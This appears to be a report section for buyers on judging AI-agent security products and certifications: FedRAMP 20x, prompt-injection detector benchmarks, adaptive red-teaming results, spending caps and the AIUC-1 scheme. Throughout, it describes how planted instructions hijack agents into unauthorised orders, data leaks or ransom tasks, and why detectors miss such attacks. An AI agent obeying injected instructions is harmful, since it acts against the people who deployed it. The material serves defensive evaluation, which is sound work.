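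For three of the eight, the service agreements also lacked consistent performance measures or ways to enforce them. GAO's sample is too small to represent the whole government, but the agencies in it had staff, federal guidance and a legal duty to do this work. A private company with fewer resources could easily collect its suppliers' reports without reading them.

#### The 20x reform

FedRAMP's 20x programme, announced in March 2025, replaces much of the written description of controls with measurable security indicators and automated evidence. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer just a pilot. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP will stop accepting new certifications under the older process on 11 June 2027.

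FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a provider to supply evidence that a safeguard is in place and further evidence that it is effective, a distinction that audits often blur. For a firewall, the provider first shows that the blocking rules exist, then that the firewall is blocking traffic. FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the safeguards themselves, not just review documents or screenshots. A buyer could ask an agent security vendor for the same evidence, showing that rules for blocking tool calls exist and that the product is blocking those calls.

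FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods of checking each indicator for a Class C certificate, which is close to the old Moderate level, and four for Class D. More methods don't guarantee better evidence, because two scripts that read the same inventory will both miss a server that the inventory omits.

FedRAMP Class A, the entry level, can be based on a SOC 2 Type II report from the past 12 months. The provider must also follow certain FedRAMP rules and address seven of the security indicators, but a separate independent assessment is optional. If a vendor advertises both SOC 2 and FedRAMP Class A, its Class A status may depend largely on the SOC 2 auditor's work.

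The reform is too recent for anyone to know whether it produces more reliable approvals. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to get a Class C certificate under the full new rules, shortly before November 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a Class C certificate from the pilot, and nearly 100 products, including one from Anthropic, had begun the process. Providers still choose their assessors in most cases, since FedRAMP says assessments by its own staff are extremely rare. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP has roughly two dozen staff.

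### What AI agents change

Under shared responsibility, customers have always managed permissions, but an agent can use those permissions in ways nobody planned. An ordinary invoicing program with access to every customer file opens only the files its code requests, while an agent with the same access chooses which files to open, and a planted instruction can influence that choice. The attacker in the Capital One breach had to steal credentials before she could exploit a role with too many permissions, but an outsider may be able to exploit an agent's excess permissions just by sending an email that the agent reads.

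Many agents also use an employee's login. A finance manager might let an agent sort invoices through her account, which can also approve payments and read salary records. Whoever does the quarterly access review would approve both permissions because the manager needs them, although the agent needs neither. If the agent sends the salary records to an outsider, the log may show only that the manager's account sent them. Giving the agent its own identity with access only to invoices would reduce the possible damage and distinguish its actions from the manager's in the log.

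An agent's behaviour can change while its security settings stay the same. Suppose a company tests an agent in May and finds that it refuses payment instructions hidden in invoices. In June the model provider releases a new version, or an employee rewrites the agent's prompt to make it more helpful, and the agent starts to follow some of those instructions. The network is still private, the data is still encrypted and the permissions haven't changed, so a dashboard that checks those settings still shows no problems. The May result no longer describes the agent the company is running, and the company would have to repeat the test to find out what had changed.

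## Testing whether an agent security product stops attacks

A company can compare two tests of its agent only if both measured the same thing. Many vendors' pages claim that a product "protects against prompt injection", but this doesn't help a company design such a test. The claim doesn't specify the agent, the attacker or the rate of protection, so almost any result would be consistent with it. Adding a number doesn't always fix this. AWS advertises that Bedrock Guardrails, its filter for what enters and leaves a model, helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. That would be true even if the filter blocked 88% for one customer and 30% for all the others.

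### Making the claim measurable

A testable claim is about one configured system, meaning a model with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft written for banks, proposes a format for such claims. Each claim states how much the agent does without approval, where it works, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. Any of these statements can fail a test. For example, a claim that people approve each action fails if the logs show them accepting everything by reflex. Each claim also lists the changes that void it, such as a new model version or wider credentials.

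The draft is about agents, but a buyer can use the same approach for a security product. Suppose a vendor says its filter would have protected the purchasing agent from the catalogue page that led to forty bad orders. Before a trial, the buyer and the vendor could agree on the following.

| What to settle | An answer for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Which agent | This model version and prompt, an ordering tool with a limit of 50,000 rupees, and this version of the filter with these settings |
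| What attacker | An outsider who can edit one supplier's catalogue page and knows which filter the company uses |
| What counts as failure | The agent places an order that no employee asked for |
| How many attempts | 300 with the filter on and 300 with it off |
| What ordinary work | 200 recent purchasing tasks that contain no attack |

The vendor's claim then becomes "an outsider who controls one catalogue page gets an unauthorised order in fewer than 1% of attempts", which a trial could disprove.

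The definition of failure needs the most care. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI systems, counts an agent as hijacked only if it completes the attacker's task. Many filter tests instead count whether the filter flagged the text. These results can differ, because a filter can miss a planted instruction that the model then ignores, or raise an alert without stopping the agent from following the instruction.

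Some scores combine blocking and logging. The testing laboratory SecureIQLab plans to give a product full marks for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it only blocks and 25% for one it only logs, according to its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026). A product that blocked half the attacks and logged all of them would score 62.5%. The scheme is reasonable because logs are useful after an incident, but a buyer who read 62.5% as the block rate would overestimate the protection.

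Averages across different harms can mislead too. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57%. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to copy and delete the user's largest files and demand a ransom. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, because a low success rate for the ransom could matter more than a high one for the email.

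### Four measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in the agreed harm. To know what the product contributes, a buyer also needs the rate with the product switched off. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark (a set of test cases that anyone can run) that generates new attacks, but it also reports results on an older, fixed set. With no filter, a recent model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, resisted more than 90% of the attacks in that older set. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. A vendor could advertise that result as perfect protection, even though the filter lowered the rate by less than 10 percentage points.

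PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Every attack success rate should therefore appear with the task completion rate, because a filter can stop every attack by blocking everything.

False alarms explain much of this kind of loss. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on harmless tool outputs, the text that an agent's tools return to it. The outputs came from replaying the correct tool calls for AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. One of the detectors, PIGuard, gave the highest possible suspicion score to a message confirming a password change.

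A false-alarm rate per output understates the disruption, because one alarm can stop a whole task. ProtectAI v2, another detector, flagged 30.1% of the 339 harmless outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the 97 tasks. Even at a 1% rate, an agent that reads 30 outputs to finish a job would hit at least one false alarm about 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰), if the alarms are independent.

The last measure is coverage, the share of the agent's actions that pass through the product. If a company sends 30 of its 40 agents through a filter that stops 95% of attacks, and attackers pick agents at random, the filter stops only about 71% of attacks overall (0.75 × 0.95). Before starting attack tests, SecureIQLab checks that each product intercepts the traffic, and a buyer should do the same. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) adds that a control should cover the agent's whole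 path, including work it delegates to other agents, not only isolated prompts.

### What a clean result shows

If testers make 300 attack attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. For a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

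If no attack succeeds in *n* attempts, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is close to 3/*n*. The bound is about 10% for 30 attempts and about 0.1% for 3,000. For 300 attempts, a single success raises it from 1% to about 1.6%.

A 1% success rate per attempt may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, because the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep that probability below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be under about 0.05%, and showing that it is that low would take roughly 5,800 attempts with no successes. Few buyers can run that many by hand, but an automated test can.

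These calculations assume that the system stays the same, that each attempt has the same chance of success, and that attempts are independent. The last two assumptions often fail. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded for every task, bringing the average close to 100%. The likely explanation is that some attacks nearly always work on a given agent and others nearly never do, even when repeated many times.

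Test cases can also be near-copies of one another. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of guardrails that inspect images of web pages, uses 6,168 pairs of test cases built from about 2,054 pages. It calculates error margins by page because cases that share a page aren't independent. If a vendor's 300 tests consist of 30 planted instructions, each tried on ten tasks, the bound could be nearer 10% than 1%.

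The bound also covers only attacks like the ones in the test. One detector in Liu's study, Horizon-Labs, caught all 584 attacks planted in the tool outputs of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. By the 3/*n* rule, it should miss at most about 0.5% of such attacks, though 5% is a more cautious figure because the 584 cases use only 62 different attack texts. The same detector missed 18% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62% on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code.

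The calculation was correct for τ-bench but didn't apply to AgentDojo or BIPIA, whose attacks and surrounding text are different. Running ten times as many τ-bench cases would have tightened the bound, but the results on the other two benchmarks would have been just as surprising. The problem is worse with real attackers, because they choose what to send and have no reason to pick something that resembles the test.

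### Why most alerts may be false

A detector with good test results can still produce mostly false alerts if attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 10 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces this:

| | Actions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 9.5 |
| Harmless actions | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
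| Total | 100,000 | about 1,009 |

Only about 1 alert in 106 is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 1% to about 0.01%.

A detector's alerts can look more reliable in a test than in use if attacks are more common in the test. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for spotting agents that break their rules, reports that 60% of one detector's alerts were real. In that test, 8.1% of the cases were violations. The detector caught 95.4% of them and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the other cases. With the same error rates and 10 attacks in 100,000 actions, only about 1 in 590 alerts would be real.

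Instead of sending every alert to a person, the company could let the product drop suspicious text automatically, which would disrupt about 1,000 harmless actions a day, or it could hold only payments and deletions for review. Either way, it should work out the daily number of alerts from its own traffic before it buys, because reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for each real attack will probably start approving actions without checking them.

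### Fixed tests

A fixed test uses the same cases every time and for every product, so its results are repeatable and it treats all products alike. It is also cheap to run. It measures false alarms well because people don't rewrite harmless text to get past a detector. In Liu's study, detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo mostly did so on τ-bench as well.

Detection rates were much less consistent. The table shows six of the fifteen detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's normal setting. For the other three columns, Liu adjusted the settings so that each detector wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless text in that test.

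| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
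| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which came thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Mozilla.ai's 2025 comparison of open guardrails, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, made this mistake when it used BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard was effective against planted instructions.

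Liu found a likely reason in PIGuard's training data, which includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The attacks in Liu's main comparison weren't among them, but they came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of document. Training on similar documents seems to matter more than training on the attack wording. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, as short prompts, but it caught only 52.1% of the outputs containing those texts, compared with 55.8% of the outputs containing texts that weren't in its training data.

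Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched its training sources for agent attacks and found nothing copied from any of the three benchmarks, but those sources do contain instructions planted in tool outputs. So a buyer should ask what a detector was trained on and test it on outputs from the buyer's own agents. Liu's absolute figures may not hold in real deployments, because both agent benchmarks are simulations and real tool outputs are messier.

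A vendor's own test set has a similar weakness. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports perfect scores for new detectors on one set of planted instructions, but warns that the developers built the set knowing what the detectors look for, a caveat few product pages include.

Fixed tests also go out of date as models improve. For *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), researchers ran a recent model on a selection of older benchmark cases, and no attack succeeded with any defence or with none. The old cases couldn't show whether any of the defences helped. On newly written cases, differences appeared:

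| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | not given |
| MELON | 20% | not given |
| DeBERTa detector | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |

The attack figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let one attack through and PromptArmor three, a difference that could easily be chance. MELON's apparent harm would be one extra successful attack. The gap in completed tasks between PromptArmor and the other two is too large to dismiss as chance.

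### Testers who adapt

In an adaptive test, the testers change their attacks based on how the system responds, as a real attacker would. Defences generally do much worse in these tests than against a fixed list of attacks. *MetaPI* (2026) tested defences adaptively and found none that kept both strong security and high task completion.

CAISI's experiment shows how to run such a test fairly. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against an agent using one random group of AgentDojo office tasks, then measured them on tasks they had set aside. This shows whether an attack works beyond the cases used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The agent ran on a Claude model from October 2024, so the percentages describe an old system, but the method is still good.

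*AutoDojo* reports a similar test with the newer DeepSeek model. With PIGuard in place, the fixed test had recorded a 0.0% attack success rate, but adapted attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time on banking tasks. The overall rate is much lower than 81%, probably in part because the model is stronger.

Public competitions bring in many more testers. CAISI's post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. The paper behind the post, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), describes plans for a newer version covering more recent models.

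An earlier competition shows how much a success rate depends on which attempts it includes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, and just over 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The organisers then used this data to build a benchmark, and attacks from it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The higher rate is closer to what an attacker who can learn from other people's successes would achieve.

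Results from adaptive attacks are harder to compare than results from fixed ones because they depend on the testers' skill, time and tools. In *MetaPI*, an automated tester built on a GPT model had a success rate of only 29%, partly because the model often refused to write attacks. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the tester was weak. A buyer can check this by having the same testers attack the agent with the product switched off. If they fail then too, their failure with the product on is poor evidence that it stops attacks.

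Adaptive testing used to require scarce specialists, but AI models can now do some of it. Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes an automated tester that adjusted each request according to what the company's web firewall had blocked or passed. The tester tried six categories of attack on a test copy of the system and found gaps worth fixing. Although this was an ordinary web firewall, an agent security vendor could test its own filter in much the same way, and a buyer can ask whether it does.

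### Limits enforced outside the model

A structural guarantee comes from ordinary software outside the model, which enforces a limit whatever the model has read or decided. The limit holds even if nothing recognises the attack. Without one, forty bad orders of 50,000 rupees would cost 2 million rupees. If the purchasing agent's ordering account is capped at 100,000 rupees a day, an attacker who hijacks the agent every time can spend at most that amount each day.

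The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to spend money and the software enforces the cap correctly. Unlike with a filter, the buyer tests this by listing every account and tool that can place an order and trying to exceed the limit through each. If any order over the limit goes through, the guarantee is false. Repeating the same blocked order 300 times adds very little evidence, because ordinary software should produce the same result each time.

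Some requirements can't become rules of this kind. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, "only approved vendors" and "a person approves purchases above 5,000 euros" suit automatic enforcement because software can check both before the order goes out. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not, because judging fairness takes judgment. An agent can also do harm while following the rules. The agent with the spending cap could still spend 100,000 rupees every day on unwanted goods.

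Published tests of such systems show encouraging results for security and less encouraging ones for cost. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with a policy outside the agent's model. With Progent, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and attacks adapted to the defense 2.6%, averaged over three simulated applications and three runs. Without it, the standard attacks succeeded 58% of the time in the Slack application, 19% in banking and 0% in office work.

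The adapted attacks did no better than the standard ones, whereas in most tests of filters they do better. The paper calls this contrast only suggestive, because the testers wrote their adapted attack by hand and a more determined team might do better. Progent also uses a language model to update its policy, so its limits depend more on a model's judgment than a fixed spending cap does.

Progent cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 47.5% to 20.8% in Slack and from 56.3% to 28.5% in office work, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. In office work, it roughly halved task completion even though the attacks were already failing without it. CaMeL had the fewest successful attacks in *The Devil is in the Context*, but it also completed few tasks. It keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions, and many ordinary tasks need the agent to act on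 what it reads.

These are drawbacks of general systems that try to cover everything an agent does. A spending cap or a read-only credential interferes far less with the agent's work, because it blocks only actions that the company never wanted. It makes sense to set these limits first and then test how much a filter adds. Koch likewise argues that runtime guardrails work best once the design has narrowed what the agent can do.

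### Independent tests of commercial products

Most of the studies above tested research systems or free detectors. Liu left out commercial online services because their models are closed. Buyers have less evidence about these services, and much of it comes from vendors.

F5, which sells application security software, has published more than most vendors. F5 (2026) reports that SecureIQLab tried 19,679 attack texts on F5's AI Guardrails product, which blocked 19,356, or 98.36%. F5 engaged the laboratory but says it had no part in designing or running the test. With this many attack texts, chance alone would move the score by only about 0.2 percentage points either way.

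The choice of test changed the result much more. The product blocked 99.33% of prompt injections in this test and 95% in another, where the same laboratory combined it with F5's web firewall. The share that got through was more than seven times as high in the second test. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 49% chance of getting at least one past the filter at the first rate and an over 99% chance at the second. F5's announcement doesn't explain the difference, and it gives no false-alarm rate, although the second test included harmless traffic.

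SecureIQLab's 2026 test plan for AI firewalls could produce better comparisons. The laboratory funds the test itself and considered 18 products, including Lakera's, Cloudflare's and Google's. It uses each vendor's recommended default settings and runs every case several times. Eight of the plan's 32 scenarios check for false alarms, for example by sending a security training document that discusses prompt injection. But the plan excludes standalone agent and MCP firewalls, so it leaves out many of the gateways that agent security vendors sell. SecureIQLab planned to publish results on 20 July 2026, but no comparative report seems to be public yet.

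Vendors also publish their own comparisons, and their products tend to win. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, whose purpose is to validate DKnownAI Guard, ranks it above products from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard caught 96.5% of attacks and correctly passed 90.4% of harmless entries, so it raised false alarms on the other 9.6%. At that rate, the company with 100,000 actions a day would get about 9,600 false alerts daily. That estimate is probably too high, because the *Comparative Evaluation* drew its 1,018 entries from eight datasets that had originally labelled all of them as malicious or harmful. Even the harmless entries must have looked suspicious, so everyday business text should cause fewer false alarms.

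NeuralTrust reports that its own product detects 92% of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, with 2.3% false alarms on 21,600 prompts. It puts its product 18 percentage points ahead of AWS's and 59 ahead of Microsoft's. NeuralTrust compares the products at matched false-alarm rates, which is good practice because a filter's setting can change its results a lot. In *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, higher sensitivity on the AWS and Google filters caught more malicious prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found that several platforms' guardrails varied widely in effectiveness and often misclassified requests to review code as attacks. A company whose agents write software should include such requests in its trial.

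None of these results gives buyers a reliable ranking of products. F5 concedes that there are no broadly accepted, rigorous standards for testing whether AI security controls work, though the AIUC-1 scheme requires some tests of its own. NSS Labs, a testing firm, proposed a framework for such tests in March 2026 with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft, according to IT Brief Australia's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026). *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a list of 17 products on the small site Agent Security Index, still marked lab results for the Akamai, Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare filters as "pending" on 20 November 2026.

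### How vendors answer poor results

Vendors often reply that a filter should be judged as one layer among several. AWS calls Bedrock Guardrails "an additional layer of safeguards", and Liu also recommends combining detectors with limits on what the agent can do. The vendors are right, but how much the layers help depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

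Liu's results suggest that detectors share blind spots. Apart from PIGuard, which had trained on BIPIA, no detector caught more than 39% of the attacks that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. A second filter of the same type might therefore add little. A spending cap should add more because it fails for different reasons. A vendor that relies on the layers argument should be willing to have the whole configured system tested with its product on and then off, rather than offer logs proving that the filter ran as a substitute.

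Vendors also object, correctly, that published test sets go stale. The old cases no longer worked against a newer model. A vendor may also reasonably complain about a bad score from an outdated version of its product. But old attacks are usually easier to stop, so a good score on an old test set is weaker evidence than a good score on a recent one. If the vendor says it has since fixed the problem, the buyer can ask for the version number and rerun the failed cases, along with some new ones the vendor hasn't seen.

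## Certification schemes and standards written for AI agents

Some newer schemes examine AI agents directly, which SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits don't have to do. The most developed is AIUC-1, which calls for outside testers to attack a certified agent every three months. An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore better evidence about an agent than a general security credential. However, the company that wrote the standard also runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells related insurance. Most alternatives either examine organisations rather than agents or provide guidance without a certificate.

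### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 and updates it every quarter. In July 2026, AIUC sent the full list of requirements with its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That version has 51 active requirements in six groups.

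| Group | Requirements | Example | Requirements for quarterly outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach, based on its task and user | 0 |
| Security | 10 | Keep the agent within its authorised actions | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person to approve each kind of change | 0 |
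| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks | 0 |

The six testing requirements cover prompt injection and other attacks (B001), harmful outputs (C010), outputs outside the agent's purpose (C011), risks the customer defines (C012), invented facts (D002) and tool calls (D004). D004 is the most useful for a buyer worried about hijacked agents because it calls for testers to check whether the agent carries out unauthorised actions, not just whether a filter flags suspicious text.

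None of the six sets a pass mark. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, claim that "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". There may be a pass mark in practice, but the requirements and controls don't state one. Under that text, two agents could both be certified even if attacks succeeded 1% of the time against one and 10% against the other. A buyer should ask how many attempts the testers made for each kind of harm and how many succeeded.

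Under the standard, a company has to decide which changes to an agent need formal approval. AIUC's example threshold, one of the few numbers in the standard, is a 10% change in test performance. A serious decline could fall below that threshold. If an engineer rewords a tool's description and the share of attacks the agent resists falls from 99% to 95%, its score drops by only about 4%, but attacks succeed five times as often.

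The other 45 requirements call for technical safeguards, policies and records. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium of security leaders that supports AIUC-1, praises AIUC-1 as an operational standard with testable requirements. That is fair for much of the list. For example, an auditor can check whether a transaction cap exists. It is less true of the two "society" requirements, because a company can meet them by either implementing guardrails or documenting them.

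#### What the standard leaves optional

AIUC divides the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". For tool calls, a company should restrict the agent to approved functions, limit the rate and value of its transactions, and log what it does. Sandboxes for code that the agent runs are a "may", as is human approval for sensitive actions. A certified purchasing agent could therefore place orders without asking anyone, though a sensible cap would limit the cost of bad orders.

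AIUC also describes some entire requirements as optional, including those on flagging risky outputs for human review (C007), monitoring the agent across its risk categories (C008) and letting users pause or stop it (C009). This is reasonable for a standard that covers both customer service chatbots and agents that spend money. But a certified agent may not have a working stop button, so buyers should ask which optional items the audit included.

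### Who tests, who audits and who issues the certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the applicant's safeguards and help fix them. AIUC then runs the technical tests, and an outside auditor examines the evidence for the controls. AIUC reviews the results and decides whether to issue the certificate.

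The second step is unusual. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from consulting for the companies whose management systems they certify, because they would be judging their own advice. Schellman says it works only as an assessor on AIUC-1 audits, which keeps the auditor out of this conflict, but AIUC still tests agents it helped to prepare. Fixing flaws before a test makes an agent safer, but the company may fix only the flaws the tests cover, much as some detectors in Liu's study did well on attacks that resembled their training data.

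Auditors for AIUC-1 are becoming easier to find. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November. BSI, Britain's national standards body, also offers the audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC itself accredits these firms, whereas a separate body such as ANAB accredits auditors for ISO/IEC 42001.

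Schellman's chief executive asked in Fortune in November who audits the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, discloses that her firm sells these services). For AIUC-1, AIUC does. AIUC also does the technical testing itself, so adding auditors won't diversify it. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to its own scheme, because if its tests miss a type of attack, they could miss it in every certified agent.

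#### The boundary and the expiry date

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include. The vendor also chooses its auditor, which creates the same pressure as in SOC 2. Zeltser advises buyers to be wary of a scope described only as "the agent", with no tools or model versions named.

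AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board that an agent be defined as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose and carry out actions. An AI agent that makes purchases fits that definition, but a filter that labels text as safe or suspicious doesn't. Many agent security products may therefore be poor candidates for AIUC-1 certification, and their buyers are more likely to encounter the standard as another list of controls in the vendor's crosswalk.

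According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate lasts twelve months and stays valid only if testing continues at least every three months. That is much more frequent than most audits, but agents can change even more often. If a vendor changes its agent at a random point between two quarterly tests, the new version will run for about six weeks on average before the next test. The standard partly covers this gap by asking the vendor to do its own testing before releasing major changes. A buyer should compare the date of the latest quarterly test with the date of the version on offer.

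### The argument over insurance

AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, and certification makes an agent eligible for it. AIUC's founders argue that selling insurance gives the company a reason to keep the standard rigorous. An ordinary auditor collects its fee whether or not the client later has a breach, but an insurer pays when a certified agent causes a covered loss, so AIUC would lose money if it certified weak agents. It could also use claims data to see which controls fail in practice and update the standard. According to the podcast notes, the insurance works through Lloyd's of London.

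This is a good argument, and few certification schemes have anything similar. The strength of the incentive depends on how much AIUC can lose. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says that AIUC doesn't carry the full underwriting risk and earns commission on policies from a partner insurer, plus a contingent commission that depends on how the policies perform.

One bad certificate would cost AIUC much less than it would cost the insurer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a certified company pays a $100,000 premium, from which AIUC gets $15,000 in commission and another $5,000 if claims stay low. If the agent then causes a covered loss of $2 million, the insurer pays the $2 million and AIUC loses the $5,000 bonus. AIUC could also lose its insurance partner after repeated losses, which would hurt it far more.

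Even if AIUC paid every claim itself, it would pay nothing for losses at a certified company that hadn't bought its insurance. An insurer can also profit from a risky agent by charging a higher premium or excluding the most likely losses. It therefore has a reason to test the agent accurately, but it doesn't need the agent to be safe.

Critics also object to AIUC's multiple roles. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that writing the standard, running the tests, issuing the certificates and selling the insurance creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were far too generous. The comparison is fair about the fees, but rating agencies didn't normally lose money when a bond they had rated defaulted, whereas AIUC loses at least a little when a certified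 agent fails.

Neither side has much evidence yet because the scheme is so new. Figures on claims against certified and uncertified agents would help, though they would have the same selection problem as the Cyber Essentials figures. For now, a buyer can ask whether the vendor bought the insurance, which losses it covers, and who receives the money. Fini, which sells customer support agents, says an agent's conformance carries "a financial guarantee". That is an overstatement, because certification does not itself provide insurance, and a policy that covers the vendor may not pay its customers.

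### How companies describe their certificates

AIUC is more careful about what a certificate means than the companies that are certified to its standard or use it to sell products. It told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety, and that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a customer has set up an agent properly.

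Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help accountants with audits, announced in May that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. The certificate supports the narrower claim that the agents met the standard's applicable requirements when AIUC tested them and Schellman examined the controls.

KPMG (2026) describes its certificate more precisely. It names one platform, aIQ Capture, and reports more than 900 technical tests on subjects including invented facts, content safety and prompt injection. But the total is weak evidence about any single risk. If 200 of the tests were prompt injections and none succeeded, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 1.5%.

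Three companies claim to be the first in their category to earn AIUC-1 certification, which is not evidence of better security. BlackLine, an accounting software company certified in November, says it is the first "agentic financial operations platform" to do so (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Fieldguide called itself the first in audit and advisory, and KPMG called itself the first of the Big Four accounting firms.

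Coverage figures now exist for AIUC-1 too. The website of an open-source testing tool, *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, advertises 100% coverage of the security group and lists four requirements beside the figure. The July 2026 release has ten in that group. The missing six include B006, on preventing unauthorised actions by agents, which is one of the most important requirements in the standard. The figure may be based on an older release or only on the requirements considered testable, but a buyer can't tell which from the percentage. The site also says its framework "does" the quarterly third-party testing that AIUC-1 requires, but a company that runs the tool on its own agent isn't a third party.

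A standard written for agents can still make crosswalks more accurate. A tool allowlist covers only a small part of the CSF outcome on access permissions, but it matches AIUC-1's requirement on tool calls (D003) much more closely, because AIUC gives restricting agents to approved functions and MCP servers as an example of how to meet it. A vendor could truthfully write "restricts the agent to approved tools, but doesn't cap transactions", and anyone could test both claims in an afternoon.

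### Combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2

On 19 October 2026, Bramwell reported that AICPA and AIUC had partnered on a certification they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other. In the earlier example of a prompt-injection filter with a clean SOC 2 report, the accountant checked who could change the filter but not whether it stopped attacks. AIUC-1 calls for tests of an agent's behaviour but covers the vendor's wider operations less thoroughly. A vendor with both has given outsiders a chance to find problems in its operations and in its agent's behaviour.

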